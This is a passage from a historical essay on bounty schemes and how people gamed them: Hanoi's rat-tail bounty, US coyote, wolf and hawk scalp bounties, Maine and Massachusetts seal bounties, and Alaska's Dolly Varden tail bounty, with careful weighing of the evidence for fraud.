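Requiring whole rats would have stopped people from collecting the bounty on rats that were still alive. It would not have stopped rat farming, because farmers could have killed most of the young and kept a few adults to breed. Farming would have become somewhat less profitable, since farmers would have had to kill a rat for each bounty, and that rat might otherwise have produced more.

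By paying for tails, the city also lost information about the disease. If it had collected whole rats and labelled them with the street they came from, doctors could have tested a sample for plague and learned which parts of the city had infected animals. Workers trained to handle the carcasses could have received them at a depot away from the centre, though this would have cost more than counting tails.

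### How much of it was gaming

No surviving figure shows what share of the tails came from live, smuggled or farmed rats. The daily forms give totals, and Vann told Franceschini that even those were "really a best guess", like the city's figures for its population and plague cases.

Rough arithmetic suggests that farms were not the main source of tails. According to Saigoneer's interview article, a pair of rats can produce 35 to 70 offspring a year, or about 9 to 18 in three months. If the city bought 200,000 tails over three months and half came from farms, the farmers would have needed roughly 5,700 to 11,400 breeding pairs from the first day. Well-fed captive rats might breed faster, and farmers could also keep caught wild rats. Even so, an operation of that size would have been hard to hide from inspectors for three months. Smuggling would not have faced this limit, because Tonkin had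 plenty of wild rats.

Large totals can occur without fraud. Saha's *A Historiography of Great Animal Massacres* mentions that the municipal authorities in Rangoon, in British-ruled Burma, recorded 345,750 rats killed in 1920–21, an average of about 950 a day. Hanoi's best day was 21 times that average, which may reflect a burst of effort in sewers that nobody had hunted before, or careless counting.

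The fall to zero in July is just as hard to interpret. The rats may have become scarce, the catchers' strike may have stopped the hunting, or the city may have stopped paying. Vann found nothing in the file that explains it. It is also unclear when the bounty ended. The French are usually said to have cancelled it once they found the farms, but a Professor Nguyễn Văn Tuấn has reportedly said that the authorities were paying four cents a rat by 1904. If so, they either continued the payments or started them again at a higher rate.

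Vann would like people to say "rat effect" instead of "cobra effect", and there is better evidence for the Hanoi farms than for the Delhi ones. But the term implies that the bounty made the problem worse. Vann says the French were furious because they were spending money and "actually increasing the number of rats in Hanoi". Showing an increase would require a count of live rats before and after, or at least a regular trapping survey, and he mentions neither in his interviews. The farms could have added rats on the outskirts while the sewer teams reduced them in the centre.

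### Plague in Hanoi after the bounty

Plague infected 159 people in 1903 and killed 110 of them. Six of the infected were French, and two of them died. Officials recorded another 263 plague deaths between 1906 and 1908, although Saigoneer's earlier article attributes all 263 to a single outbreak in 1906 caused by "the infected rat population".

Infected rats probably spread the disease, but that doesn't show that the bounty was responsible. Ships and trains kept bringing rats from places where plague was already established, and the colonial exhibition of 1902–03 brought much more cargo into Hanoi. Some Vietnamese families also hid sick relatives because they were afraid of what the authorities would do. Blaming the bounty would require evidence that it left more rats in the city than there would otherwise have been, or that smuggled rats carried the infection. The 1903 cases came soon enough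 after the bounty for either to be possible. By 1906, any extra rats from 1902 would have been dead for years, and the size of later generations would have depended on how much food and shelter was available in the city.

The French turned to harsher measures. They quarantined the sick, burned their belongings and often their homes, and seized the bodies of the dead. In one case they surrounded a house with a pit of lye and set the house on fire, and burning rats ran out. People demonstrated against the burnings and the seizure of bodies they needed for funeral rites. Vann points out that the authorities did not burn French houses where plague broke out. He thinks the harsher measures "seem to have helped weaken the impact" of the plague, but he is uneasy about that conclusion.

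## Scalp bounties in the United States, 1871 to 1905

Between 1871 and 1895, American states and counties spent nearly $2.4 million on bounties for dead animals and birds. Palmer collected the figures from 29 states for his 1896 US Department of Agriculture survey, *Extermination of Noxious Animals by Bounties*, and thought the real total was above $3 million. Many county records were missing. Some had burned, and some new clerks could not understand their predecessors' books and did not know that thousands of dollars had already been spent.

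Palmer set out five conditions for exterminating a species with bounties. The scheme must cover nearly the animal's whole range, pay the same rate everywhere, offer enough to make people hunt, cost less than the damage, and guard against fraud. No state acting alone could meet the first two. The federal government paid no bounties, so every state, and often every county or township, chose its own animals, rates and forms of proof. Those differences caused much of the trouble described in the survey.

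### Coyotes cross into California

In March 1891 California began paying $5 for a coyote scalp, while Nevada, next door, paid 50 cents. Claimants brought thousands of scalps to California's county offices, and Palmer called it "notorious" that many came from neighbouring states and even from Lower California, in Mexico. Nevada reported few coyotes killed.

Palmer alleged that scalps were imported into California but cited no case. Nevada's low count fits his account, but hunters there may simply have thought 50 cents was poor pay. A count of California's scalps by county would be better evidence, since imported scalps should have turned up mostly near the borders.

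California required claimants to hand in a scalp with the ears and nose attached and to swear to the time and place of the kill. The kill had to be in the same county and within the last three months. Every quarter the county's board of supervisors counted the scalps, issued certificates for the money due and had the scalps burned.

California paid out $187,483 in coyote bounties in 18 months and then stopped paying, but the offer stayed open until the legislature repealed the act in January 1895. Hunters went on killing coyotes and collecting certificates. J. W. Ingram killed 73 in Kern County in 1893, and the state controller refused to pay him his $365. The California Supreme Court sided with the controller in *Ingram v. Colgan*. Henshaw explained that the act promised $5 a coyote without naming a total, so the legislature had never lawfully set any money aside. At most, he wrote, the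 act "pledges the good faith of the state".

By the end, hunters held or had cashed certificates worth $475,100, equal to the bounty on 95,020 coyotes. The figure comes from *Bickerdike v. State* (Angellotti, 1904), a later ruling by the same court. The treasury had paid about two-fifths of the total. Two governors relayed suggestions that some of the unpaid claims were fraudulent, and in 1901 the legislature let the holders sue, which gave the state a chance to challenge the claims in court.

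The state did not take that chance when Charles Bickerdike sued on 892 claims, which a bank and two other buyers had bought from the hunters for cash. The state's lawyers argued about procedure and offered no evidence against any claim, and the trial court awarded him $59,680 of the $72,330 he wanted. Angellotti admitted that the system was "not so perfect as to prevent the consummation of fraud" but held that a certificate was enough unless the state could show something wrong with it. By then the state had little evidence to offer, because burning the scalps had stopped people from claiming on them twice but had also destroyed the only physical evidence.

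California's price difference was the largest, but bounties varied elsewhere too. In 1895 the counties of South Dakota's Black Hills paid from $1.50 to $5 for wolves and coyotes. North Dakota paid $2, Montana and Wyoming $3, and Iowa $5. According to Palmer, scalps moved between the Black Hills counties, and claimants collected bounties in Iowa on coyotes from South Dakota. Counties next to large forests or Indian reservations had a similar problem even when rates were the same, because they paid for animals that had bred on land outside their control.

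### Heads, tails and the wrong birds

Where one county paid for heads and another for tails, people collected twice on the same small animals. Even a careful clerk could pay for a ground squirrel that another county had already paid for. One North Dakota county first asked for the heads of ground squirrels, then the tails, then a year or two later all four feet, and finally gave up the bounty. Palmer doesn't say what went wrong each time, but changing the body part could have let people claim again on animals they had kept.

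Other claimants passed off dog skins as wolf or coyote scalps. As late as 1905, the *Lincoln Evening News* reported that some Nebraska state officials feared county clerks could not tell a yellow dog's scalp from a wolf's. History Nebraska, the state historical society's website, quotes the article.

Birds caused even more confusion. Pennsylvania's "scalp act" of 1885 paid 50 cents for a hawk or owl. B. H. Warren, the state ornithologist, studied the act and reported that officials in some counties had accepted the heads of domestic fowl, partridges, pheasants, cuckoos and shrikes. They also accepted nighthawks, which eat insects and are not hawks. Warren's report establishes this at least as an allegation, and his own notes on the heads would document it.

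Ignorance probably explains many of these payments, but officials also had a financial reason not to look closely. A notary or justice of the peace earned 20 cents for taking a claimant's sworn statement, and lost that fee if they recognised a chicken and rejected the claim.

New Hampshire wanted to pay only for hawks that harmed poultry or other birds, so it asked each town's elected officers, the selectmen, to certify that a hawk was harmful. The state treasurer remarked that they had probably not been "elected on account of their proficiency in ornithology". In 1894 he also noticed that four or five towns were claiming for large numbers of bears. He joked, or at most insinuated without naming anyone, that if the other 234 towns were "equally successful in breeding wild animals for the State market", the bill would come to nearly two million dollars.

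Palmer thought counties should pay only for species that a clerk could readily recognise, and the English sparrow was not one of them. Illinois spent $55,600 on sparrows under its 1891 law, and Michigan spent $61,800 under three laws. The payments encouraged people to kill similar-looking native birds.

### Holes, oaths and skulls

Several states tried to prevent double claims by asking for the whole skin, marking it and giving it back. Hunters wanted the skin back because it had value. *Coyotes in Their Economic Relations* (Lantz, 1905), a bulletin from the same federal department, gives the value of a coyote pelt as between 50 cents and $1.50.

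Each state put its mark in a different place. Vermont punched two quarter-inch holes in the ear, Wyoming punched one half-inch hole in the ear or sometimes a small one in the foot, and Utah cut the letters B P into the neck. Palmer noted that a claimant could cut the punched foot off a Wyoming skin, present the rest in Utah, then remove the head and send it to a state that required only scalps. He predicted that the marks would probably increase fraud in practice, but gave no example of anyone cheating this way. Any one of the marks would have worked much better if every state had used it and checked for it.

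In 1895 Montana began requiring full pelts instead of scalps. *April 24 on this day in Montana history* (2012), which summarises a Miles City newspaper, attributes the change to people buying scalps from furriers in Chicago and elsewhere, who used the rest of the pelt for clothing. The new rule excluded purchased scalps, but it also excluded some honest claims. Many people objected to it because a poisoned wolf sometimes travelled a long way before it died, and often they could recover only the scalp.

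Sworn statements were the usual defence against importing. Montana's 1895 law also required affidavits from two residents who knew the claimant and believed him. A false affidavit was punishable by one to ten years in prison, and anyone who patched a punched skin or presented it again risked a $500 fine or three months in jail. Palmer mentions no convictions, and California had required an oath throughout the period when importing was supposedly notorious. Residents who could vouch for a claimant's character would seldom know where a particular coyote had died.

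Despite its penalties, the Montana law did not mention rearing animals for the bounty. Kentucky and New Mexico required affidavits that nobody had raised the animals for the reward. Whether this requirement stopped anyone is unknown, and a person willing to raise wolves for the bounty might also have been willing to lie in an affidavit.

British Columbia had the most convincing check. It paid only for a few large predators, and only after the claimant had sent the skull to the Provincial Museum and the curator had examined it. The province claimed almost complete immunity from fraud, but it would not have counted any fraud that the curator missed. Still, there were good reasons for the method to work. An animal has one skull and cannot live without it, the curator could tell a dog from a wolf, and all the claims went to one place under one rule. Like a scalp, a skull gives little evidence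 of where an animal lived or who raised it, so people could still import or rear animals for the bounty.

The method was also practical only for small numbers of animals. In 1887 Montana paid bounties on 712,192 ground squirrels and 189,678 prairie dogs. At one minute each, a curator would have needed more than four years of ten-hour days to examine them.

Later laws tightened the procedure locally. The Minnesota Legislature (1901) required the claimant to show the town clerk the whole wolf. The clerk and witnesses then watched the scalp being removed, and the claimant buried or destroyed the carcass. This rule would have made a scalp from a Chicago furrier useless and stopped anyone from claiming for the head in one place and the tail in another. But the claimant paid the clerk 25 cents for each certificate, so Minnesota repeated Pennsylvania's mistake of paying the checker for approvals.

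Kansas tried to prevent people from reusing scalps. From 1907 the county clerk had to burn them personally, with the county treasurer watching, according to KSGenWeb's *Bounties*, a transcription from a 1912 state encyclopedia. Requiring two officials made it harder for a careless or dishonest clerk to put scalps back into circulation. As with the other remedies, nobody seems to have measured fraud before and after the change.

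### Spending limits in Texas and Montana

Even honest claims could use up a state's money, so the Texas law of 1891 set aside $50,000 and stated that the act would cease to operate once that was spent. Palmer reports that this kept spending within the limit but "practically repealed the law", because the fund ran out some months before the legislature met again.

His complaint is fair if Texas wanted its coyotes hunted steadily, since the survivors could breed while nobody was paying bounties. But the states without such a clause did not sustain the hunting either, and several ended up in debt.

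| Law | Money set aside | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Montana, 1879 | No figure given | No recorded payments in four years, apparently because the rate was too low |
| Montana, 1887, squirrels and prairie dogs | No figure given | Funds exhausted in six months |
| Colorado, 1889 | No fixed amount | Other bills on the same fund went unpaid, and the state supreme court struck the law down |
| Texas, 1891 | $50,000, after which the law lapsed | Spending stopped at $50,000 |
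| California, 1891, coyotes | None | $475,100 in certificates |
| Montana, 1892, coyotes | $12,000 | The legislature had to find another $17,313 |

Montana also had trouble with its bounties on larger animals. In 1883 the territory offered $1 for a full wolfskin, and by the end of 1884 it had paid for 5,540 wolves, 1,774 coyotes, 568 bears and 146 mountain lions. It repealed its bounty laws in 1887 because it could no longer afford the claims, according to *EXTRA! Montana Newspapers Stories 1864-1922* (2017).

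The $12,000 that Montana set aside in 1892 limited only what the treasurer could pay without asking for more. Hunters could keep killing coyotes, and the state would owe them for each one. The California court explained in Ingram's case that a legislature can withdraw a bounty offer at any time, but the state owes the money once somebody has met the offer's conditions. Texas avoided this debt because its law ended the offer when the money ran out.

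The cap did not reduce the share of false claims. If a tenth of the scalps in Texas were false, a tenth of the $50,000 was wasted, and the fund ran out sooner for honest hunters. The cap also rewarded speed, which gave anyone with a store of old scalps an advantage over hunters who still had to find coyotes.

Hunting clubs controlled their costs by offering a fixed sum in prizes, which did not rise with the number of birds killed. In 1888 the Virginia Field Sports Association offered $100 in prizes, and its competitors killed nearly 1,000 hawks. Palmer estimated that a state bounty would have cost more than five times as much. Killing fewer hawks, however, might have been better for Virginia's farmers.

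Montana's 1895 law changed who paid for the bounty by adding a special tax of one and a half mills per dollar, or 0.15%, on the value of horses, cattle and sheep. Stockmen received nearly all the benefit of the bounty, and the tax gave them some reason to care whether bounty claims were genuine.

### Merriam's estimate for Pennsylvania

The most damaging figure in the survey comes from Pennsylvania, which mostly received the animals it had offered to pay for. C. Hart Merriam, who headed the federal government's research on birds and mammals, estimated that the state had spent $90,000 destroying animals worth $3,857,130 to save poultry worth $1,875.

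He reached this in a few steps:

- A claim cost 70 cents, made up of the 50-cent bounty and the official's 20-cent fee. Dividing $90,000 by 70 cents gives 128,571 animals.
- Each animal would have eaten at least 1,000 mice a year, or the equivalent in insects, and each mouse would have cost a farmer 2 cents a year. That makes each predator worth $20 a year, or $30 over the 18 months that the law was in force.
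- 128,571 animals at $30 each come to $3,857,130.
- On the other side, he allowed for 5,000 chickens killed each year at 25 cents apiece, which comes to $1,875 over 18 months.

The figure of 128,571 therefore comes from a division rather than a count, and is less exact than it looks. It includes weasels and minks, although Palmer repeated the calculation as if it covered only birds. It also includes any chickens and cuckoos that clerks mistook for birds of prey.

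Merriam's figure of 1,000 mice a year works out at just under three a day. *Birds of Pennsylvania* (Warren, 1890) lists the stomach contents of 287 owls from several states, which allow a rough test. Mice were found in 149 of them, but the species differed greatly. Of 47 long-eared owls, 40 had eaten mice, and some stomachs held three or four. Of 30 great horned owls, only one had eaten mice, while 16 had eaten poultry or game birds. Merriam's figure seems reasonable for the long-eared owl and badly wrong for the great horned owl. Among hawks, the small sparrow hawk ate insects more often than mice, with insects in 83 of 133 stomachs and mice in 55.

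His valuation of the mice is more doubtful. It assumes that when an owl eats a mouse, the farm has one fewer mouse for the whole year. But mice breed quickly, and many of the mice that owls caught would soon have died anyway.

He also greatly underestimated how many chickens the birds killed. If 128,571 predators killed only 5,000 chickens a year, each killed one about every 26 years. Yet 21 of the 287 owls had eaten poultry or game birds shortly before they died. That share is probably too high for owls in general, because people may have been more likely to shoot owls near henhouses. But if just 1% of the predators killed a chicken on an average day, they would have killed about 469,000 a year. Over 18 months, that loss would be worth $176,000, nearly twice the cost of the bounty.

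Even so, Merriam was probably right that the law did more harm than good. If chicken losses were that high and the killing prevented all of them, the law would have come out $86,000 ahead before counting the mice. The mice would have cancelled that gain if they caused even a forty-fifth of the loss he estimated. But $3.86 million is not a reliable measure of the harm.

Pennsylvania had put the wrong animal on its bounty list. A hunter who shot a long-eared owl and took its head to the justice was honest, unlike the people who submitted sewn tails or smuggled scalps. Better verification would only have made the state more efficient at destroying birds that helped farmers.

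### Wolf farms in Nebraska

The best-known American story of farming pests for a bounty comes from Nebraska. At the end of 1901 the state nominally added $1 to a county bounty of up to $3 for each wolf or coyote scalp, but it had run out of money and owed claimants about $25,000.

*An Illegal Business* (1902), a report in a Nebraska newspaper on 3 January, described rearing wolves and coyotes as a thriving industry in several parts of the state, with some people keeping families of as many as sixty animals. Its source, deputy auditor George Anthes, had been "told on reliable authority" that people were making a business of it, and he pointed to claims for sixty or more scalps at a time. He had also been told that careless county clerks threw scalps away and that claimants retrieved them and used them again.

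By 20 January a more elaborate version of the story had reached the *New York Times*. History Nebraska reproduces the text. In this version, the auditor had investigated and concluded that farmers and ranchers in the west of the state were breeding the animals for the bounty, and said it paid better than raising hogs. One farmer had reared more than 100 wolves over the summer from "several animals he had trapped and penned up".

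Neither newspaper names a farmer or a county or mentions a prosecution. David Bristow of the Nebraska State Historical Society, writing in Nebraskaland (2018), found the reports "suspiciously vague" and wolf farming implausible at $4 a head. He writes that ranchers in the west wanted the whole state to pay for killing wolves, while many people in the east thought ranchers would kill them anyway. Stories of wolf farms helped the eastern side and gave the auditor's office an explanation for many unpaid bills.

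Other parts of the story may be weaker than the claim of profit. Coyotes have four to eight young a year and sometimes more, according to Lantz. At $4 each, the young of one penned female could have brought in $16 to $32 a year, which might have been worthwhile for a farmer with plenty of scraps and dead stock to feed her.

The details make less sense. Rearing 100 young from litters of that size would take roughly 13 to 25 breeding females, far more than "several animals". The farmers also supposedly waited until October and November to kill the pups. Nebraska paid the same for a pup as for an adult, so a farmer who wanted only the bounty would have killed the pups in spring and saved months of feeding. The only obvious reason to wait was the fur, worth $1.50 at most for a coyote.

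Anthes's large claims could also have been honest. Ingram killed 73 coyotes in California in one year. A North Dakota farmer named Lesmeister killed 325 in 1913, according to Prairie Public (2019).

The number of scalps claimed in Nebraska was not unusual either. The state's unpaid claims rose from about $17,000 when the legislature met in 1901 to $25,000 at the end of that year. At $1 a scalp, the increase represents about 8,000 animals. Kansas, just to the south, paid bounties on 19,152 coyotes in the year to June 1904, at only $1 each.

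Rearing in Nebraska is therefore only a second-hand allegation. A written report of the auditor's investigation could raise the grade if it named farms or described a visit to one, but the newspapers do not quote one and Bristow does not mention one. The reuse of discarded scalps has the same grade, although it is easier to believe because people could do it without raising wolves if a clerk was careless.

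The legislature paid the old claims and ended the bounty, then brought it back in 1905 at $5 for a large wolf but only $1.25 for a coyote. By November, claims averaged no more than $100 a month. One newspaper attributed this to wolves becoming scarce. The lower rate for coyotes may also explain it, since it would have discouraged honest hunters as well as any breeders. Claims did not stay low. In 1907 the state auditor announced that there was no money left to pay them, according to the McCook Gazette's *Research tips and McCook Brick Company* (2024).

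Palmer had already heard similar stories elsewhere. People had reportedly taken hawk and owl eggs from nests and hatched them under hens to collect bounties on the chicks. In Iowa, raising coyotes was also "said to be more profitable" than raising sheep. He named nobody in either story, so both are rumours.

Sparing animals was easier than rearing them and almost impossible to prove. Suppose a hunter in Nebraska finds a female coyote in her den with six pups. Killing them all earns him $28. Killing only the pups earns him $24, and he can return next spring for another litter if nobody else finds her first. People said that Lesmeister, who held receipts for $21,237.50 in bounties, killed the young and spared the adults out of sentiment rather than for profit, but he denied it.

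Some states paid less for pups. In 1905 Montana paid $10 for a grown wolf and $3 for a pup, on the grounds that a pup could not kill cattle as efficiently. The lower rate made sparing the mother less profitable, but it also gave a hunter who found a den a reason to leave the pups until they were worth $10.

### What happened to the wolves and coyotes

Palmer concluded that bounties had not exterminated a single species in the United States. Virginia had paid bounties on wolves almost from its first settlement, at times as much as $25 each, and still had wolves two centuries later. Ada County in Idaho paid for more than a million rabbits over 17 years and then gave up. Even Bermuda, which covers less than 20 square miles, abandoned its sparrow bounty after spending more than $2,500 over two years.

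Wolves had nearly disappeared east of the Mississippi by 1896, but he credited farms and towns more than bounties. On the Great Plains, where there were fewer settlers, high bounties had made little visible difference in some places. In Montana, ranchers got rid of wolves in the 1920s with the help of salaried government hunters, according to *EXTRA! Montana Newspapers Stories 1864-1922*.

Some of Palmer's evidence only weakly supports his conclusion. He noted that New York had dropped its bear bounty because the number killed rose every year, but the increase could mean more bears or more hunters. He also thought it safe to say that coyotes had increased in California in the four years since bounty payments stopped, and took this as a sign that the bounty law had achieved little. If they did increase, the bounty may have been limiting their numbers.

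Lantz had the same difficulty with Kansas, where the number of coyotes killed hardly changed from year to year. He thought hunting was probably keeping the coyotes in check and that they would be far more abundant without it. But the yearly total could also have been steady if bounty hunters were killing only part of each year's surplus.

Sheep owners cared about how many sheep they lost. Growers put their losses to wild animals in 1892 at 3 to 7% in New Mexico, 5% in Nebraska and 10 to 25% in central Texas. In 1905 Lantz reported an average of 5% from several states and estimates of 20% in parts of the Southwest. These figures are growers' guesses from different places, so they could hide a real improvement or decline, but nothing in them suggests that another decade of bounties had solved the problem.

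Lantz thought sheep owners should try fences. Farmers in the Cape Colony in southern Africa had put up wire netting to keep out jackals, and after ten years one of them reported lower herding costs, fewer deaths and more lambs. A fence costs a lot to build, but unlike a bounty it doesn't require proof that a jackal is dead, and a farmer can judge the result by counting his sheep.

Palmer accepted that widespread bounties on wolves, coyotes and panthers had slowed their increase somewhat, while those on ground squirrels and gophers had achieved little or nothing. He thought a bounty on large predators could be a legitimate use of public money if several states paid it, the cost stayed reasonable and the payments lasted long enough. But he had found almost no state that could keep up a high rate for more than a few months.

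## Seal noses in New England and trout tails in Alaska

While western states paid bounties on coyotes, Massachusetts and Maine paid them on seals, which fishermen blamed for eating fish they could have caught. For *Seal Bounties in Maine and Massachusetts, 1888 to 1962*, Lelli, Harris and Aboueissa (2009) searched state, county and town accounts and found records of 40,521 payments under four laws.

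| Law | Proof | Payment | Bounties on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts, 1888–1908 | Tail | $1, then $3 from 1892 | 9,689 |
| Maine, 1891–1905 | Nose | 50 cents, then $1 from 1895 | 22,916 |
| Massachusetts, 1919–1962 | Whole skin and nose | $2, then $5 from 1933 | 6,001 |
| Maine, 1937–1945 | Nose | $1 | 1,915 |

In 1888 a Massachusetts legislator, Mr Dexter of Lowell, opposed the bill because he thought a seal's flippers looked so much like its tail that claimants would be paid five times for each seal. The legislature still chose the tail as the proof required for the bounty.

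Under the early laws, a claimant took the nose or tail to an official of the town where the seal had died. The town paid the bounty and later recovered the money from the state in Maine or the county in Massachusetts, so it lost very little if its official accepted a fake.

### Noses made from hide

In January 1904, authorities charged several men with making fraudulent seal bounty claims in Portland, Maine. Two of them had reportedly handed in 86 fake noses in one day. Another allegedly admitted collecting $1,000 from the city with fake noses the previous year. The men could make many noses from one hide, so they did not need a dead seal for each nose.

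Portland's claims rose from 208 in 1903 to 2,632 in 1904. The dates don't quite fit the confession, because $1,000 at $1 a nose would have taken 1,000 noses, and Portland supposedly paid for only 208 in all of 1903. The yearly figures most likely show when the state repaid the city, so noses the city bought in 1903 would appear under 1904. Otherwise, Portland's officials bought more than twelve times as many noses after the scandal as before it.

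Maine's claims rose from 2,448 to 5,606, and Portland accounted for about three-quarters of the increase. Claims in the rest of the state rose by about a third. That could mean more fraud or a good year for hunting.

The charges and the reported confession document the counterfeiting, although Lelli and colleagues mention no verdicts. Nobody knows how many of the 2,632 noses were fake, and Lelli and colleagues allowed for anything from none to all of them in their estimates. If 208 was a normal annual count for Portland, more than 2,000 were probably fake.

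Small towns may have been harder to cheat. In 1940, under Maine's later law, twelve people collected seal bounties in the fishing town of Stonington. Eight received $5 or less and the highest earner received $17, so someone who arrived there with 86 noses would have attracted attention.

### Maine seals in Massachusetts

Maine repealed its seal bounty in 1905. After that, a seal killed in Maine earned no bounty there, but anyone who passed it off as a Massachusetts seal could collect $3 for its tail. Bounty claims in Massachusetts rose between 1906 and 1908.

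In January 1908, several men from Maine were in trouble over bounty claims they had made the year before in Salem, Gloucester, Quincy and three other Massachusetts towns. One man reportedly said the tails came from real seals he had killed in Maine, but claiming for them in Massachusetts would still have been illegal. The *Boston Daily Globe* headline began "Thought they had right to". Newspapers also reported that the men had made as many as 150 tails from a single pelt. At $3 each, those tails would have brought in $450, instead of the $3 bounty for one seal.

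The two accusations affect the count of dead seals differently. An imported tail came from a dead seal, and Lelli and colleagues count it as one because they were studying the whole Gulf of Maine. A tail cut from a pelt added nothing to the number of dead seals. The accused man also had an obvious reason to admit to importing tails and deny making them, since only importing sounds like a misunderstanding. Both claims are only allegations, taken from newspaper reports of what people said.

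Some officials apparently refused to pay. The men had allegedly made false claims in Lynn and Norfolk, among other towns, but neither of these two paid any seal bounties between 1906 and 1908. Boston's payments rose from 136 in 1906 to 406 in 1907 and 1,491 in 1908, but Lelli and colleagues could not confirm any fraud there. Massachusetts repealed its bounty later in 1908.

### A whole skin for each seal

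When Massachusetts brought the bounty back in 1919, it required the whole skin as well as the nose. A seal has only one skin, and anyone who cut it up to make fake tails could no longer use it for a claim. Lelli and colleagues judge that this made fraud much harder. The accusations of fraud they found in newspapers all date from the first decade of the century.

It is hard to tell from the payments how much fraud the new rule prevented. Massachusetts paid for far fewer seals a year under the second law than under the first, but seals were probably much scarcer by then. The bounty was also lower until 1933, and a whole skin was more trouble to carry than a tail. Eleven years without bounties separated the two laws, so the required proof never changed while everything else stayed the same. Raising the payment to $5 increased claims only briefly, and 1941 was the last year in which Massachusetts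 paid more than 100 bounties.

Maine offers a rough comparison with Massachusetts. In 1937 it went back to paying for noses, the proof that had failed in Portland, and Lelli and colleagues report no fraud under that law either. But Maine had tightened other rules. Claimants had to live in an eligible county, of which there were only two at first, and claim within two days of the kill. Those rules may have kept counterfeiters away, or there may have been too little money in seals by then for anyone to bother. The lack of a scandal in Massachusetts after 1919 is therefore weak evidence for the skin rule. The better argument for the rule is that each seal can supply only one skin, as each animal in British Columbia could supply only one skull.

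A skin was no better evidence than a tail of where a seal had died. From 1937 the bounty on a seal was $1 in Maine and $5 in Massachusetts, so people again had a reason to bring seals from Maine to claim the higher bounty. Massachusetts also paid the town clerk 50 cents for each bounty, repeating a mistake that Pennsylvania and Minnesota had made.

### How many seals died

To estimate how many seals the bounty hunters killed, Lelli and colleagues started with the recorded payments and made three corrections. (They used a total of 40,251, apparently a slip for 40,521, which is what their state figures add up to. Correcting it changes the results by less than 1%.)

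For the low estimate, they assumed that nobody claimed a bounty in the years with missing records. They also removed every Portland claim from 1904 and every claim from the suspect Massachusetts towns between 1906 and 1908, a total of 4,109. This left 36,142 seals. For the high estimate, they assumed that claims continued at the last known rate through the missing years and that every suspect claim was genuine, which gave 45,166.

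The third correction was for seals that hunters shot but failed to recover. Seals hit on a ledge usually lunged back into the water, and thin ones sank. Lelli and colleagues assumed that hunters lost between half and two-thirds of the seals they killed, so they doubled the low estimate and tripled the high one, giving a range of 72,284 to 135,498 seals killed.

The suspect claims make up about a tenth of all the payments. Even if every Boston claim from 1907 and 1908 was also false, the share would be about 15%. Seals that were shot but never recovered make a much bigger difference, and the evidence about them is thin. One fisherman told a state survey in 1946 that "anyone will shoot three and get one", but he was arguing for raising the bounty to $4. Estimates for adult harp seals shot in the water in Canada are that around half are lost. If the share in New England was close to that, the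 payments understated the number of seals killed, despite the fake noses.

Lelli and colleagues conclude that the bounty probably reduced the seal population, partly because hunters killed several times as many seals as were left afterwards. Observers counted 5,796 harbour seals on the Maine coast in 1973, so the population might have been about 15,000, including seals hidden underwater. This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because the killing took place over several decades while the survivors kept breeding. The drop in claims between the earlier and later laws is better evidence. Harbour seals may even have vanished from parts of the Massachusetts coast.

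But fishermen wanted to get rid of seals even without a bounty, and killing them was legal almost everywhere until Congress protected marine mammals in 1972. Payments had nearly stopped by the early 1940s, yet there were still few seals thirty years later. By 2001, after about as long under legal protection, observers counted 38,014 in Maine and New Hampshire. This suggests that unpaid shooting also held the population down, although a population that was very small in 1941 would have taken a long time to recover even without it.

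The money at least went where seals and fishermen were most likely to interfere with each other. Lelli and colleagues divided the Maine coast into 15 zones and found that towns paid more bounties where there were more seals and more people. These two factors alone explained 73% of the variation between zones. But the seal counts were from 1973 and the census figures from 1950, and Portland's fake noses would have inflated the bounty total for one of the more populous zones.

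Nobody knows whether fishermen caught more fish. They complained about seals just as much after seals became scarce. Other people in Maine, especially hotel owners, liked having seals around. From 1940 to 1945 it was illegal to kill a seal within two miles of Green Island, even though the state still had a bounty law.

### Twenty thousand tails

The Dolly Varden is a spotted charr that people often mistake for a trout. Many Dolly Varden move between lakes and the sea. Alaska's salmon canneries regarded the fish as a pest that ate salmon eggs and young salmon.

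In 1920 Dennis Winn, of the US Bureau of Fisheries, started a bounty on these fish at Bristol Bay. *Dolly Varden and Arctic Charr Predation*, a chapter of a history of salmon research on Kodiak Island, gives the payment as 2.5 to 5 cents a fish. The canneries and the territorial and federal governments contributed. During the Depression, a federal work-relief agency funded the bounty to get money to local people.

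Ross Coen, writing for the Alaska Historical Society, reports that 24 Alaska Natives and six white residents around Becharof Lake delivered 60,387 tails in 1929–30 and received $3,019.35, or about $100 each. Many claimants took their payment vouchers straight to the local store, and eventually some began taking buckets of tails there instead. In 1939 a federal fisheries agent wrote approvingly of storekeepers who accepted tails in exchange for food. In another district, according to Animalia's *Dolly varden trout*, people threaded 40 tails, worth a dollar at 2.5 cents each, onto a hoop of baling wire and smoked them over a fire.

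This made the tails convenient to store and trade, but it can't have made them easier to identify. The Alaska Department of Fish and Game's *Dolly Varden* distinguishes charr from trout by their spots, which are light on a dark body in charr and dark on a light body in trout. A tail on its own lacked most of those spots. An agent who bought tails from a storekeeper also couldn't ask the person who had caught the fish.

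In 1939 the fish biologist Carl Hubbs investigated the federal management of Alaska's salmon fisheries and found that many of the tails came from young salmon and other valuable fish. The Department of Fish and Game, without naming Hubbs, gives the proportions for 20,000 tails submitted that year. More than half came from coho salmon, so the bounty had paid for at least 10,000 coho. Rainbow trout made up more of the rest than Dolly Varden did, which means that less than a quarter of the tails came from Dolly Varden.

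Native Trout Fly Fishing's *Salvelinus malma lordi* gives more exact figures of 71% coho and 19% rainbow trout, which would leave at most 10% for Dolly Varden. It credits the figures to a 2002 book by Behnke. The website applies them to every tail the scheme bought, about six million according to an Alaska Department of Fish and Game leaflet. That is almost certainly a misreading, since nobody is known to have examined that many, but the percentages do fit the department's description of the 20,000 tails.

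The three-quarters figure may not apply to the earlier tails. Hubbs was looking into abuses, and nothing indicates that the 1939 tails were typical. The share of wrong fish might have grown over the years as people learned that nobody was checking, or as Dolly Varden became harder to catch in places where people had netted them for two decades.

Physical examination showed that some tails came from the wrong species, but not why people handed them in. Someone with a net full of small, similar fish could have misidentified them, as Pennsylvania officials did when they paid hawk bounties for cuckoos. Someone else could have knowingly handed in young coho for five cents each, which would have had the same effect on the salmon.

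This failure was worse than Portland's in that it also harmed the fishery. A fake nose only cost Maine a dollar, but a coho tail used up part of the budget and meant the death of a salmon, which the canneries were trying to prevent.

The bounty may also have unintentionally saved some sockeye by killing young coho, which eat other salmon. In 1927, a biologist at Kodiak Island saw young coho eating the eggs of sockeye, the canneries' main catch there. The Department of Fish and Game describes young coho as more effective predators of salmon fry than Dolly Varden are.

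### Were Dolly Varden eating the salmon?

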